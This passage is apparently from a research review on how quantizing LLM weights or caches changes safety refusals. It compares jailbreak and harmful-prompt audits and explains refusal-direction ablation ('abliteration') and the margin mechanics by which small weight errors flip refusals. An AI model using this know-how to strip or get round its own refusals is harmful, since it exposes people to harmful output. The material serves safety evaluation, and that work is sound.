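
### Good quality scores and lost refusals

Kadadekar tested an assumption that developers might make, that a quantized build is as safe as its original if its quality scores hold up. The study covers six models from four families: Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion weights, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 and 7 billion, Mistral 7B and Phi-2. Its 51 combinations of model and format comprise six references and 45 quantized builds: 34 in GGUF formats from Q8_0 down to Q2_K, five in 4-bit AWQ and six in 4-bit GPTQ. The reference is the 16-bit original where Kadadekar had one, but the counts imply that two models had a Q8_0 build as their reference instead.

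Each combination answered about 735 prompts for quality and 468 for safety. One quality score, BERTScore, uses another language model's internal representations to measure how closely a reply matches the meaning of a reference answer. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words the two share, and a third score measures coherence. The safety prompts include harmful requests from AdvBench, jailbreaks, questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and questions that test for social bias (BBQ).

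Within each model, Kadadekar correlated the quality scores with the safety scores. All 36 pairings had a positive correlation in some models and a negative one in others. BERTScore, for example, rose with judged refusal in three models and fell with it in the other three. This is weaker evidence than it may appear, because if quality and refusal were unrelated and either sign were equally likely, chance alone would produce mixed signs across six models 31 times in 32. The result does count against a strong link that holds for every model, which the shortcut needs. Kadadekar also treats the correlations as a rough screen and relies more on individual builds.

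Kadadekar calls a build a hidden danger if its quality is at most 2 points below the reference's and its refusal rate is at least 10 points lower. Nine builds met both conditions, and a tenth narrowly missed the quality condition.

| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 |
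| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.46 | −15.91 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q3_K_S | +0.98 | −13.64 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Q2_K | +2.39 | −12.27 |
| Mistral 7B (near miss) | Q2_K | −2.12 | −11.36 |

Every change in the last column is a whole multiple of 1/220, so each refusal rate presumably comes from 220 prompts. If so, the GPTQ build of Llama 3.2 1B refused 150 fewer prompts than its reference, and Mistral's GPTQ build refused 27 fewer. Chance is a poor explanation for even the smaller drop. If the refusal labels had changed on as many as 66 prompts (30%), a net change of at least 27 would occur by chance only about once in a thousand tries.

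The table includes seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds. The two builds of Qwen2.5 1.5B lost both quality and safety, so a quality test would catch the problem. By elimination, the two builds of Qwen2.5 7B were the only AWQ and GPTQ builds that Kadadekar's full set of checks didn't reject.

The GGUF builds changed much less. The judged refusal rate changed by no more than 2.73 points in any of the six Q4_K_M builds, although one of them failed other checks. Q5_K_M was the smallest format with no rejections. Kadadekar suggests it as a cautious starting point for a review, but one that still needs safety testing.

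The size of a loss depends on how one counts refusals. The table uses what Kadadekar calls direct refusal, which is separate from the judge's labels. By the judge's count, no Q3_K_S build changed by more than 8.18 points, so the Q3_K_S build of Llama 3.2 1B exceeds the 10-point threshold only on the direct measure. The largest AWQ and GPTQ losses remain above 50 points on both measures. Kadadekar reports that relabelling with the second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, left all ten builds in the same category. The two judges agreed on 91.1% of the AdvBench replies and 86.1% of the jailbreak replies, but only 73.8% of the TruthfulQA replies. Sonnet was stricter about replies that gave harmful content with a disclaimer.

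Kadadekar also looked for a warning sign inside the models, using 17 versions (the 16-bit, AWQ and GPTQ ones). Neither the change in the model's uncertainty about its first token nor the change in how well its confidence was calibrated separated the dangerous builds from the others. The refusal direction, a pattern in the activations associated with refusing, barely changed even in builds that had lost most of their refusals. Its cosine similarity to the original's was above 0.97 in every build, where 1 means the same direction. The neurons that responded most differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much quantization error as other neurons, but this ratio was about the same in dangerous and ordinary builds. None of the four measures would have worked as a safety check here, though with only 17 versions, the analysis could have missed a moderate difference.

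A simpler screen, based on how the models word their refusals, did better. Models tend to open refusals with a few stock phrases. The builds that lost refusals also worded the remaining ones in more varied ways and at greater length. Kadadekar combines four such changes into the Refusal Template Stability Index (RTSI):

RTSI = Σ w_i · φ_i

The four features are the share of refusals that use the most common opening, the rate of distinct openings, the entropy of the openings (a measure of how evenly the model spreads its refusals over them) and the average length of a refusal. φ_i is the size of the change in feature i from the reference, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across the study's builds. The weight w_i is proportional to how strongly feature i correlates with lost refusals. In the GPTQ build of Llama 3.2 1B, the most common opening's share fell by 33.5 points and the average refusal grew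 by about 68 tokens. This build's index was 0.43.

With a cutoff of 0.10, the index sends 22 of the 45 builds to full safety testing, including all ten in the table. The rate of distinct openings alone catches nine of those ten. However, Kadadekar set the features, weights and cutoff on these same 45 builds. Recalculating the weights with one build left out at a time gave the same result, but other builds of the same model were still in the data, so this was not a test on an unfamiliar model. Kadadekar says anyone using the index elsewhere should recalibrate it. The work it saves is also limited, because it needs the build's replies to harmful prompts, and generating those is a large part of a safety test.

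Kadadekar worked alone, tested models with at most about 7 billion weights, and used single-turn English prompts. This limits how far the results generalise, but it doesn't explain why AWQ and GPTQ did so much worse than GGUF on the same models.

### No method is safest for every model

Kharinaev and colleagues compared four quantization methods, AWQ, QUIK, QuIP# and AQLM, on two models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has had safety training with reinforcement learning, and they treat Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 as having had none. QUIK rounds weights to an even grid but leaves some of the most important ones unquantized. QuIP# and AQLM use vector quantization, which replaces a group of weights with entries from a table instead of rounding each weight separately. QuIP# also applies a Hadamard rotation first. The team quantized the models to 4 bits with AWQ and QUIK, to 2 bits with AQLM, and to both with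 QuIP#.

They used prompts from XSafety, an existing English set, and from a harder selection of it that they call OpenSafetyMini. To build OpenSafetyMini, they had GPT-4o estimate ten times how likely a model would be to decline each question. They dropped questions that averaged below 50 out of 100 and removed others by hand, which left 1,067. Gemma 2 27B judged the replies and agreed with human labels 92% of the time. They also tested an "abliterated" copy of the Llama model, which had its refusal direction removed. The table gives the share of OpenSafetyMini replies judged safe and the accuracy on SafetyBench, the multiple-choice test of safety knowledge.

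| Version | Llama, safe replies | Llama, SafetyBench | Mistral, safe replies | Mistral, SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.06% | 73.9% | 84.82% | 68.7% |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 89.50% | 72.5% | 83.13% | 68.8% |
| QUIK, 4 bits | 93.25% | 74.6% | 76.38% | 62.2% |
| QuIP#, 4 bits | 84.44% | 63.3% | 79.48% | 65.9% |
| QuIP#, 2 bits | 84.25% | 54.7% | 70.10% | 60.6% |
| AQLM, 2 bits | 89.03% | 59.8% | 77.88% | 65.9% |
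| Abliterated | 63.26% | 73.9% | not tested | not tested |

QUIK was the safest 4-bit method for Llama, where it gained 0.2 points, and the least safe for Mistral, where it lost 8.4. Fewer bits didn't always mean less safety. The 2-bit AQLM build of Llama gave more safe replies than the 4-bit QuIP# build, and the 2-bit AQLM build of Mistral gave slightly more than the 4-bit QUIK build. Each figure comes from a single build, so small differences may not recur with another calibration set, but the gap between QUIK's results on the two models is large.

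The abliterated model is a good test of whether measuring safety knowledge can replace measuring behaviour. Its share of safe replies was about 30 points below the original's, yet its average SafetyBench score was the same. On the illegal-activities questions it scored 70.5%, against the original's 46.4%. By contrast, the 2-bit AQLM build of Llama lost 14 points on SafetyBench, but its share of safe replies fell by only 4 points. A developer who compared these two models on SafetyBench alone would have preferred the abliterated one.

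Five linguists also labelled the replies of four Llama versions, with separate categories for ambiguous replies and for errors such as gibberish or repetition. The safe share was 90.59% for the original, 90.75% for the 4-bit QUIK build and 78.81% for the 2-bit QuIP# build. About half of the fall at 2 bits came from unsafe replies, which rose from 7.36% to 13.45%, and most of the rest came from errors, which rose from 0.69% to 6.28%. The drop in the safe share therefore combines two different failures, since a garbled reply is useless but doesn't help anyone do harm. The audit did not use a separate set of harmless requests to test for over-refusal.

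### Precision combined with sampling temperature

Temperature controls how randomly a chat service chooses tokens. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely token (greedy decoding), and at 1 it samples from the model's own probabilities. If quantization has made a refusal only slightly more likely than an answer, random sampling might make the model refuse less often.

Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, tested nine instruction-tuned models from six families at 16 bits, 8 bits (GPTQ) and 4 bits (AWQ). They used six temperatures from 0 to 1, which gave 161 configurations and about 322,000 replies. A panel of six models judged the replies.

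Quantizing to 4 bits left the attack success rate the same or lower for seven of the nine models. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, which already had the weakest safety of the nine. Its rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Prasad and Pal conclude that standard 8-bit and 4-bit builds can be reasonable for models with strong safety training. A lower attack success rate isn't necessarily an improvement, though, since over-refusal and garbled replies can also lower it. The study also changed the quantization method and bit width together, so it can't separate the effect of 4 bits from that of AWQ.

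Temperature had more effect on whether the model made the same decision each time. For vulnerable models, the rate at which decisions changed reached 53.0% at temperature 1, even where average attack success changed little. An index of the two settings' joint effect ranged from −0.195 to +0.045 and was mostly negative, meaning that their combined damage was usually smaller than the sum of their separate effects.

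Larsen, in *The Instability of Safety*, found similar instability without comparing precisions. Larsen gave four models with 7 to 12 billion weights 876 harmful prompts under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. Between 18% and 28% of the prompts got a refusal under some combinations and an answer under others. Two single runs would disagree less often, because 20 attempts give more chances for at least one to differ.

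These random changes partly cancel in an average. If labels change at random on 20% of 220 prompts, the net shift has a standard deviation of √44, or about 6.6 prompts, which is 3 percentage points. Two audits of that size could easily differ by 5 points because of sampling alone, but a loss of 20 or 60 points needs another explanation.

### Larger, reasoning and mixture-of-experts models

Most models in these audits are small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. Large open models increasingly use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some of the weights, and many models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. No 2026 audit of ordinary weight quantization appears to cover large models of either kind in the way Kadadekar covers small ones. The same gap exists for models that developers release only at 4 bits, which have no 16-bit original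 for an auditor to compare them with.

The nearest evidence concerns the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, kept the weights at 16 bits and quantized only the cache. They tested 11 models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights, including the mixture-of-experts model Mixtral-8x7B. Their main measure is the share of the original model's refusals that turn into compliance. It excludes changes from compliance to refusal, so it doesn't show the net shift.

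The bit width at which refusals collapsed varied greatly between models. On AdvBench, Qwen-2.5-7B lost 90.3% of its refusals with a 4-bit cache, while Mistral-7B lost 15.2%. Gemma-2-9B kept its refusals at 3 bits but lost 91.8% of them at 2 bits. Mixtral's refusals decreased gradually before it lost 93.1% of them at 2 bits. Larger size helped somewhat. Mistral-Small-24B kept its refusals with a 4-bit cache, unlike Mistral-7B, but Qwen-2.5-72B still lost 98.4% of its refusals at 2 bits.

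Very low precision also caused some over-refusal. With a 2-bit cache, Yi-9B refused 85.2% of XSTest's safe prompts, up from 2.0%, while complying with more than half of the unsafe ones it had previously refused. Xu and colleagues interpret this as the model losing its ability to distinguish safe prompts from unsafe ones.

*ReasoningGuard* (2025) includes a small check on two reasoning models, with and without a 4-bit weight format called NF4. With quantization, the harmfulness score on AdvBench went from 1.3 to 1.4 for R1-Llama-8B and from 1.4 to 1.3 for R1-Qwen-32B. These results offer limited reassurance, because the models were tested with a safety defence that already made harmful replies rare, leaving little room for quantization to show an effect.

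Researchers have studied activation quantization less than weight quantization. *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities in Aligned LLMs* tested seven ways of speeding up a model by approximating its activations, including activation quantization, and found consistent losses of safety across ten models. A W4A4 build may therefore be less safe than a W4A16 build of the same model.

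### Comparing bit widths and formats

The audits measure different things, so the figures below are best compared within each row. Kadadekar's figures are the largest changes in judged refusal in either direction, and Kharinaev and colleagues' are shifts in the share of safe replies on OpenSafetyMini.

| Audit and builds | 8 bits | 4 bits | 2 to 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadadekar, GGUF | up to 2.6 points | up to 2.7 points | up to 8.2 points at 3 bits, 16.4 at 2 |
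| Kadadekar, AWQ and GPTQ | not tested | up to 56.8 (AWQ) and 51.4 (GPTQ) | not tested |
| Kharinaev and colleagues, Llama | not tested | −8.6 to +0.2 points | −8.8 to −4.0 points at 2 bits |
| Kharinaev and colleagues, Mistral | not tested | −8.4 to −1.7 points | −14.7 to −6.9 points at 2 bits |
| Prasad and Pal, GPTQ at 8 bits, AWQ at 4 | usually neutral | attack success no higher for 7 of 9 models | not tested |

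The audits mostly found that 8-bit weights change little. Kaya found near-zero shifts for 8-bit builds, except that a Q8_0 build of Llama-3.2-3B complied 2.8 points less often than its original. That difference was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests, and another 8-bit build of the same model showed no shift on the same prompts. *Q-resafe* (2025) is an exception, reporting attack success of 39.1% at 8 bits and 42.4% at 4 bits, but its evaluation generates 49 replies per request under different sampling settings, which is a much harder test than a single reply.

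Different 8-bit formats can have different effects on refusals. In tests by Xu and colleagues, Qwen lost 0.2% of its refusals with a simulated 8-bit integer cache, 7.1% with one 8-bit floating-point format and 30.3% with another. Both floating-point formats are options in vLLM, a program for serving models to many users. They have fewer bits for a number's digits than the integer format because they use some for its exponent.

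At 2 and 3 bits, losses are larger and more common, but their size depends on the method. AQLM's 4-point loss on Llama at 2 bits is smaller than the loss from QuIP# at 4 bits.

The audits disagree mainly about 4-bit models, especially those quantized with AWQ. Kadadekar rejected four of five AWQ builds, while Prasad and Pal found no rise in attack success for most of theirs. For a Mistral 7B chat model, Kadadekar found that AWQ lowered the refusal rate by 15.9 points, while Kharinaev and colleagues found that it lowered the share of safe replies by 1.7 points.

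Rounding alone doesn't easily account for Kadadekar's figures. An AWQ or GPTQ build with a scale for every 128 weights averages a little over 4 bits per weight, versus about 4.9 for Q4_K_M, so somewhat larger losses would be unsurprising. But Q3_K_S, at only about 3.6 bits per weight, never changed judged refusal by more than 8.2 points. Calibration on generic text could be part of the reason, since both AWQ and GPTQ depend on it.

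The software may be another part of the explanation. Kadadekar ran the GGUF builds in llama.cpp and the AWQ and GPTQ builds in two other programs. Each model has one reference, which appears to belong to the GGUF series, so the AWQ and GPTQ comparisons changed the program along with the format. Programs can differ in how they lay out a conversation for the model or in the system prompt they add, and either can affect refusals. Two results fit this explanation. AWQ and GPTQ round weights in quite different ways, yet their losses on each Llama and Mistral model were within 7 points of each other. Both also raised the BERTScore of Llama 3.2 1B by more than 8 points, and it isn't obvious how rounding errors could improve answers that much. Neither result proves it, and a weakness shared by the two methods would also make their losses similar.

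An individual build can also be broken. Kaya's GPTQ build of Qwen2.5-3B lost 9.3 nats per token, which multiplies perplexity by more than 11,000, while the AWQ build of the same model lost 0.08. Keeping some layers at 6 bits didn't help. GPTQ worked normally on Llama-3.2-3B, so the fault lay in how GPTQ ran on Qwen2.5-3B. Kaya excluded the broken build, but an audit that included it would have recorded a terrible result for GPTQ. The joint collapse of quality and safety in Kadadekar's Qwen2.5 1.5B builds could be a similar failure.

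Differences in prompts and judges explain some of the remaining disagreement. Kharinaev and colleagues counted any safe reply, including harmless answers that weren't refusals, whereas Kadadekar counted refusals. Mistral's results are especially sensitive to the counting method. For its Q4_K_M build, the keyword pattern and the judge gave refusal rates 65.45 points apart, far more than the loss Kadadekar reports for either its AWQ or its GPTQ build. Running the 16-bit original in the same program as the AWQ and GPTQ builds, with the same conversation layout and judge, would show how much of the 4-bit loss comes from quantization.

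## Why perplexity can miss a change in refusal

Perplexity gives every token in the test text the same weight, and very few of those tokens bear on whether a model refuses. Wikipedia articles and harmless conversations rarely involve a choice between refusing and answering. Even in a text made up entirely of refusals, that choice would account for only a small part of the average, because a model mostly makes it in the first few words of a response, and the next hundred follow from them.

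### A near-tie at the first token

A token's score before the conversion to probabilities is its logit. If only two candidates matter, say "Sorry" and "Sure", the probability of "Sorry" depends on the margin m, which is its logit minus the other one:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

Suppose the original model has a margin of 0.08 on a harmful prompt, and rounding the weights lowers it by 0.20, to −0.12. The probability of "Sorry" falls from 52% to 47%. Under greedy decoding, the reply now begins with "Sure", and the model answers instead of refusing. On a prompt where the original margin is 4, the same change lowers the probability from 98.2% to 97.8%, and the reply still begins with "Sorry".

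In the near-tied case, the log-likelihood of "Sorry" drops by 0.10 nats. If the other 199 tokens of the refusal are as likely as before, the average loss rises by 0.0005 nats and perplexity by 0.05%. No ordinary perplexity test would detect that change. Random sampling reduces the effect on refusals, since the build would refuse this prompt only about five fewer times per hundred attempts.

Near-ties between possible next tokens are common enough that small numerical changes can alter a model's output. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), changing only the number of prompts processed at once altered 320 of 32,640 next-token choices in a small 16-bit model. *The Channel Geometry of Refusal* describes a much larger failure, in which refusals collapsed when the key-value cache was quantized, while perplexity rose by only 3%.

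*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2025), which Kaya cites, is the source of the idea that refusal depends on the opening of the reply. Kaya's figures for the 16-bit models support this idea, though the models differ. With no tokens supplied, Llama-3.2-3B gave harmful replies to 6.4% of harmful requests. Supplying the first two tokens of a compliant reply raised that to 29.0%, and supplying eight raised it to 30.6%. For Qwen3-4B, the figures with zero, two and eight tokens were 0.4%, 3.2% and 10.5%, so its refusals depended less on the first two tokens.

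### Three models, three results

Kaya compared each build with its original in the same program, using the same prompts and judge. This avoids the software change that complicates Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ results. The main builds use plain 4-bit round-to-nearest quantization with a scale and an offset for every 64 weights, for a total of 4.5 bits per weight.

The first test was the forced start described earlier, with eight tokens supplied. In the second, the free start, the models wrote their whole replies to 400 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak. Kaya had looked for effects on 200 other WildJailbreak prompts and kept these 400 back to check those effects. The table gives the shift in harmful or compliant replies, in percentage points.

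| 4-bit build | Forced start, judge | Forced start, human labels | Free start, judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +6.2 | +19.4 | −2.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0 | +0.7 | −10.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | −1.6 | −4.0 | +3.8 |

The 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B was more likely than the original to continue a harmful reply that the software had begun. The judge's labels and the human labels both show this increase but differ on its size, and the interval for the human estimate runs from +6.0 to +33.4 points. The interval is wide because Kaya labelled only 25 of the 393 pairs of replies in which the judge had found no harm. Each of those 25 stands for about 16 prompts, so changing one label moves the estimate by 2.8 points. The human evidence is firmer for the pairs on which the judge's two labels differed, because Kaya labelled all of them. Where only one reply in these pairs was harmful, it came from the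 4-bit build 34 times and from the original nine times.

Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of the jailbreak prompts at 16 bits and 34.8% at 4 bits. The 4-bit build stopped complying with 54 prompts and started complying with 13. The 8-bit build showed no clear change (−1.3 points). The 4-bit drop was about the same when Kaya allowed replies to be three times as long.

Small tests can be misleading. Qwen3-4B's 4-bit build complied 10 percentage points more often than the original on the 200 exploratory prompts, but 3.8 points more often on the new prompts, where the difference was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests.

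The early-token account fits Llama's result well. When Kaya supplied a short generic opening for the replies to the same jailbreak prompts, the 10-point drop shrank to an insignificant 1.3 points, so the build differs mainly in how it begins a reply. The account fits Qwen2.5-3B less well, because most of its shift appears after the opening is fixed. Even so, with no opening supplied, its harmful replies to plain requests rose from 1.6% to 4.3% (from nine replies to 24).

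Ranking the builds by lost likelihood would have given the wrong order. Llama lost the least at 4 bits, 0.038 nats per token, but had the largest shift in the free start. Qwen2.5-3B lost 0.265 nats under MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format, nearly twice its loss under plain rounding, but its forced-start shift was only −0.7 points. Kaya ran no task benchmark, so accuracy might have ranked the builds better.

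Llama's quantized build complied with fewer jailbreaks, but it had not become better at recognising harm. It also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, 15.2% against the original's 9.5%, though not more of XSTest's plain harmless requests. The odds of compliance fell by about a third on the harmful prompts and by about two-fifths on the harmless jailbreak-style ones, roughly what a general reluctance towards that style of prompt would produce. The comparison on harmless jailbreak-style prompts was exploratory, with 17 prompts refused only by the quantized build and five only by the original, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain.

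### Is any error of the same size enough?

These shifts have two possible explanations. Refusal might be so sensitive that any disturbance as large as 4-bit rounding shifts a given model in the same direction, or the direction might depend on the particular rounding error. To test which explanation holds, Kaya built 16-bit copies of the models with artificial errors. Some copies have the weights W + aE, where W is the original weights, E is the rounding error (the restored 4-bit weights minus W), and a sets the size and sign of the error. Others use a shuffled E or Gaussian noise of the same overall size.

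The earlier example of four weights rounded to a grid of step 0.10 shows what each copy contains. The rounding errors are 0, +0.01, −0.02 and −0.04.

| Copy | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, W | 0.70 | −0.31 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Real error, W + E | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Mirrored, W − E | 0.70 | −0.32 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Half, W + ½E | 0.70 | −0.305 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
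| Double, W + 2E | 0.70 | −0.29 | 0.08 | −0.04 |
| Shuffled (one example) | 0.66 | −0.31 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Gaussian (one example) | 0.72 | −0.34 | 0.14 | 0.06 |

The real, mirrored, shuffled and Gaussian errors all have the same sum of squares, 0.0021. Kaya shuffled errors only within each group of 64 weights and matched the Gaussian noise to the real error row by row.

For each model, Kaya then repeated the test in which it had shifted, which was the forced start for Qwen2.5-3B and the free start for Llama-3.2-3B. Losses are in nats per token and shifts are in points.

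| Copy | Qwen2.5-3B, loss | Qwen2.5-3B, shift | Llama-3.2-3B, loss | Llama-3.2-3B, shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half error | +0.033 | +2.7 | +0.005 | −5.8 |
| Actual 4-bit build | +0.144 | +6.2 | +0.038 | −10.3 |
| Double error | +0.855 | +10.7 | +0.224 | −17.8 |
| Mirrored error | +0.131 | −3.0 | +0.061 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled, three copies | +0.155 to +0.180 | −1.8 to +2.7 | +0.066 to +0.069 | −7.3 to −1.0 |
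| Gaussian, three copies | +0.138 to +0.178 | −2.5 to +2.0 | +0.061 to +0.067 | +0.3 to +6.5 |

A 16-bit copy with exactly the same quantization error as the 4-bit build reproduced both shifts in refusal, at +4.8 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −10.7 for Llama, which rules out the 4-bit software as the cause. The six copies with random error averaged +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama. Mirroring the quantization error reversed the sign of both estimated shifts. Neither mirrored copy differs significantly from its original model, but each differs clearly from the 4-bit build.

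Kaya concludes that the direction of each shift depends on the specific rounding error. The evidence for this is good, particularly the steady change from the mirrored error to the doubled one, but it doesn't show that rounding is worse for refusal than random noise. One Gaussian copy of Llama raised compliance by 6.5 points, and the six random shifts have a standard deviation of about 5 points. The real build is 9 points below their mean, which is less than two standard deviations. Rounding error could be an unlucky draw from the same distribution, and six draws are too few to tell.

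Llama may also tend to refuse more when its weights change. All three shuffled copies complied less often than the original, by 4.8 points on average. Kaya estimates that up to a third of the real shift would stay the same if the error changed sign.

The half-size error is the clearest case of perplexity missing a change. Llama's loss rose by only 0.005 nats, but compliance had already fallen 5.8 points, more than half the full shift. (For Qwen2.5-3B, the shift at half size was not significant.) Geometry explains the mismatch. Kaya measured loss on the original model's own replies, so moving the weights in either direction makes the predictions worse. Near this minimum, the increase in loss grows roughly with the square of the error. But the margin between refusing and answering rises in one direction and falls in the other, roughly in proportion to the error. Halving the error should therefore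 cut the increase in loss to about a quarter, but the shift in compliance only to about a half.

At half size, the measured losses were 23% and 13% of the full loss, while the shifts were 44% and 56% of the full shift. This pattern fits Felicio's finding that the share of changed tokens follows the square root of KL divergence. Together, they suggest that a better 4-bit method could bring perplexity almost back to its original level well before it removed the shift in refusals.

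### The same Llama model in two audits

Kadadekar's AWQ build of Llama 3.2 3B refused 23 points less often than the reference, and the GPTQ build refused 21 points less often. Kaya's AWQ build of the same model showed no clear change in compliance (+1.0 point). Kaya's GPTQ build complied 5.2 points less often, a change in the opposite direction from Kadadekar's result.

The builds share names but differ in how they were made. Kaya made both with mlx-lm, a program for Apple hardware, using its default calibration text, and Kadadekar used other software. If the direction of a shift depends on the specific error, two builds called "AWQ, 4 bits" can easily shift in opposite directions. Kaya compared the weight errors directly and found that GPTQ's had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to those of plain rounding.

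Even that comparison doesn't predict behaviour. MXFP4's errors in Llama were almost unrelated to those of plain rounding (0.07), but it reduced compliance by 16.0 points. AWQ reproduced Qwen2.5-3B's shift, at +4.8 points, but not Llama's. Chang, Zhang and colleagues found in *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLMs?* that different 3- and 4-bit methods tend to have larger errors on the same texts, with an average correlation of 0.82 between their errors. But the size of the error on a text doesn't show whether a refusal becomes more or less likely.

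A different rounding error explains a change of sign more easily than a loss of over 20 points, which is larger than even the shift from Kaya's doubled error. The difference in scoring between the two audits probably matters here. Kadadekar counted direct refusals, while Kaya checked whether the reply delivered what the prompt requested. A build that stops using its usual refusal wording but still gives no help would show fewer refusals by Kadadekar's measure and no change by Kaya's. *Technical report 142*, a self-published account of the same 51 combinations, reports gaps of more than 20 points between pattern-matched and judged refusal rates in 23 of them.

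The audits also used different prompts. Kadadekar mixed direct harmful requests with jailbreaks, whereas Kaya tested the AWQ and GPTQ builds of Llama only on jailbreaks. On direct requests, Kaya's plainly rounded Llama build complied slightly less often than the original (4.4% against 6.4%), but this doesn't establish how AWQ or GPTQ would behave. The two audits agree about Q4_K_M. In Kaya's tests, it lowered compliance by 1.2 points for Qwen2.5-3B and raised it by 2.5 points for Llama. Neither shift was significant, but 15.8% and 11.5% of the labels changed, respectively.

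### Predicting changes from decision margins

Several researchers have tried to turn the near-tie example into a general theory, so that the original's margins would show which decisions a build will change. The simplest version treats quantization as random noise. If the noise has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ, a decision with margin m changes with probability

Φ(−|m| / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That gives 50% for an exact tie, 16% for a margin of σ and 2.3% for a margin of 2σ.

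The formula does well on some kinds of decision. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) tested it on language models that fill in several tokens at a time. At W4A4, about half of the choices with margins below 0.1 changed. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) examined reward models, which score replies, and found that between 88.9% and 100% of the changed preferences had margins below 2σ. *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) found that uncertain answers to questions about social bias were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones. Up to 21% of answers changed in its tests while the overall bias score stayed the same.

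The noise model may also explain the sudden collapses with low-bit key-value caches. Xu and colleagues show that a refusal has less than a 5% chance of changing while its margin exceeds 1.65σ and more than a 25% chance once the margin is below 0.67σ. If most refusals have similar margins, removing one more bit can raise the chance from below 5% to above 25% for nearly all of them. If the margins vary widely, refusals should disappear gradually, as Mixtral's did at first.

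But some decisions that should have been safe still change. When a 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B judged which of two replies was better, the noise model in *The Vulnerability Window* predicted changes in 23.6% of decisions, but 37.6% changed, including some with margins of 3σ to 5σ. Razan and Shivam (2026) found a similar problem with refusals in *A First-Order Theory of Decision Flips Under Post-Training Quantization*. According to Kaya, they compared random weight noise with real 4-bit error, and the noise predicted too few changes at the first token. They also found that the refusals that broke were the weakest ones in the original model. On general text, by contrast, Felicio found that random noise changed a median of 14% more tokens than real compression with the same KL divergence.

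Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) propose a different rule in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them*. Across 16 models, they found that quantization shrinks margins instead of adding random noise, and shrinks them more for some kinds of decision than for others. As *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) presents it, the new margin is roughly

m′ ≈ c · m + b

With c between 0 and 1, shrinkage alone can't change a greedy decision, because c · m has the same sign as m. The decision changes only if the offset b or added noise pushes the reduced margin past zero. Shrinkage still makes a refusal easier to overturn by sampling or by a slightly different prompt. *HiFA4* (2026) reports some evidence of shrinkage from 4-bit attention, which narrowed the gap between the top two tokens even on questions the model still answered correctly. *Sirius-Tiamat* tested a small model that picks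 from a list of options and found a downward offset with noise, but no general shrinkage.

In Kaya's results, zero-mean noise explains why an 8-bit or Q4_K_M build can change many labels without a clear shift in either direction. It is a poor explanation for Llama's 54 changes one way and 13 the other, because at a compliance rate close to half, noise should cause similar numbers of changes each way. The imbalance requires an offset, and the mirrored and scaled copies suggest that its sign and size depend on the rounding error. When nearly every reply is a refusal, noise alone can produce a net shift, because there are few compliant replies to change back. This could explain part of Qwen2.5-3B's rise from nine harmful replies to 24.

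Margins are therefore better at identifying vulnerable prompts than at predicting whether a build will refuse more or less overall. In *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026), the quantized agents mostly repeated mistakes that the originals already made occasionally, and only 0.18% of the failures were new. This suggests using margins to choose which prompts to test first on a build, starting with those on which the original sometimes complies.

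### The refusal direction

A text-based test can show that refusals changed but not what happened inside the model. Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, offer something to measure there. Their method averages a model's activations at one layer and token position over harmful prompts, and again over harmless ones. The difference is the refusal direction:

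r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

Removing the component of the activations along the direction r makes a model answer harmful requests, and adding r makes it refuse harmless ones. A quantized model might refuse less often because this direction has changed.

Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, compared the refusal direction in compressed and original versions of the Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B chat models. With 8-bit quantization and with AWQ, the direction stayed at the same layer and position, and its cosine similarity to the original direction was between 0.990 and 0.996. Pruning, which sets some weights to zero, reduced the similarity to between 0.34 and 0.90. They conclude that this is why quantized models stay safer than pruned ones.

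Their results give reason for doubt. They report attack success for the pruned models but not for the quantized ones, so the claim that quantization preserved safety relies on earlier studies. Two pruned versions of Llama-2-7B had almost the same similarity (0.35 and 0.34), but one complied with 17% of plain harmful requests, close to the original model's 16%, and the other with 60%. Some of the low similarities may also come from comparing directions at different token positions. The only pruned model whose direction stayed at the same layer and token position had a similarity of 0.90.

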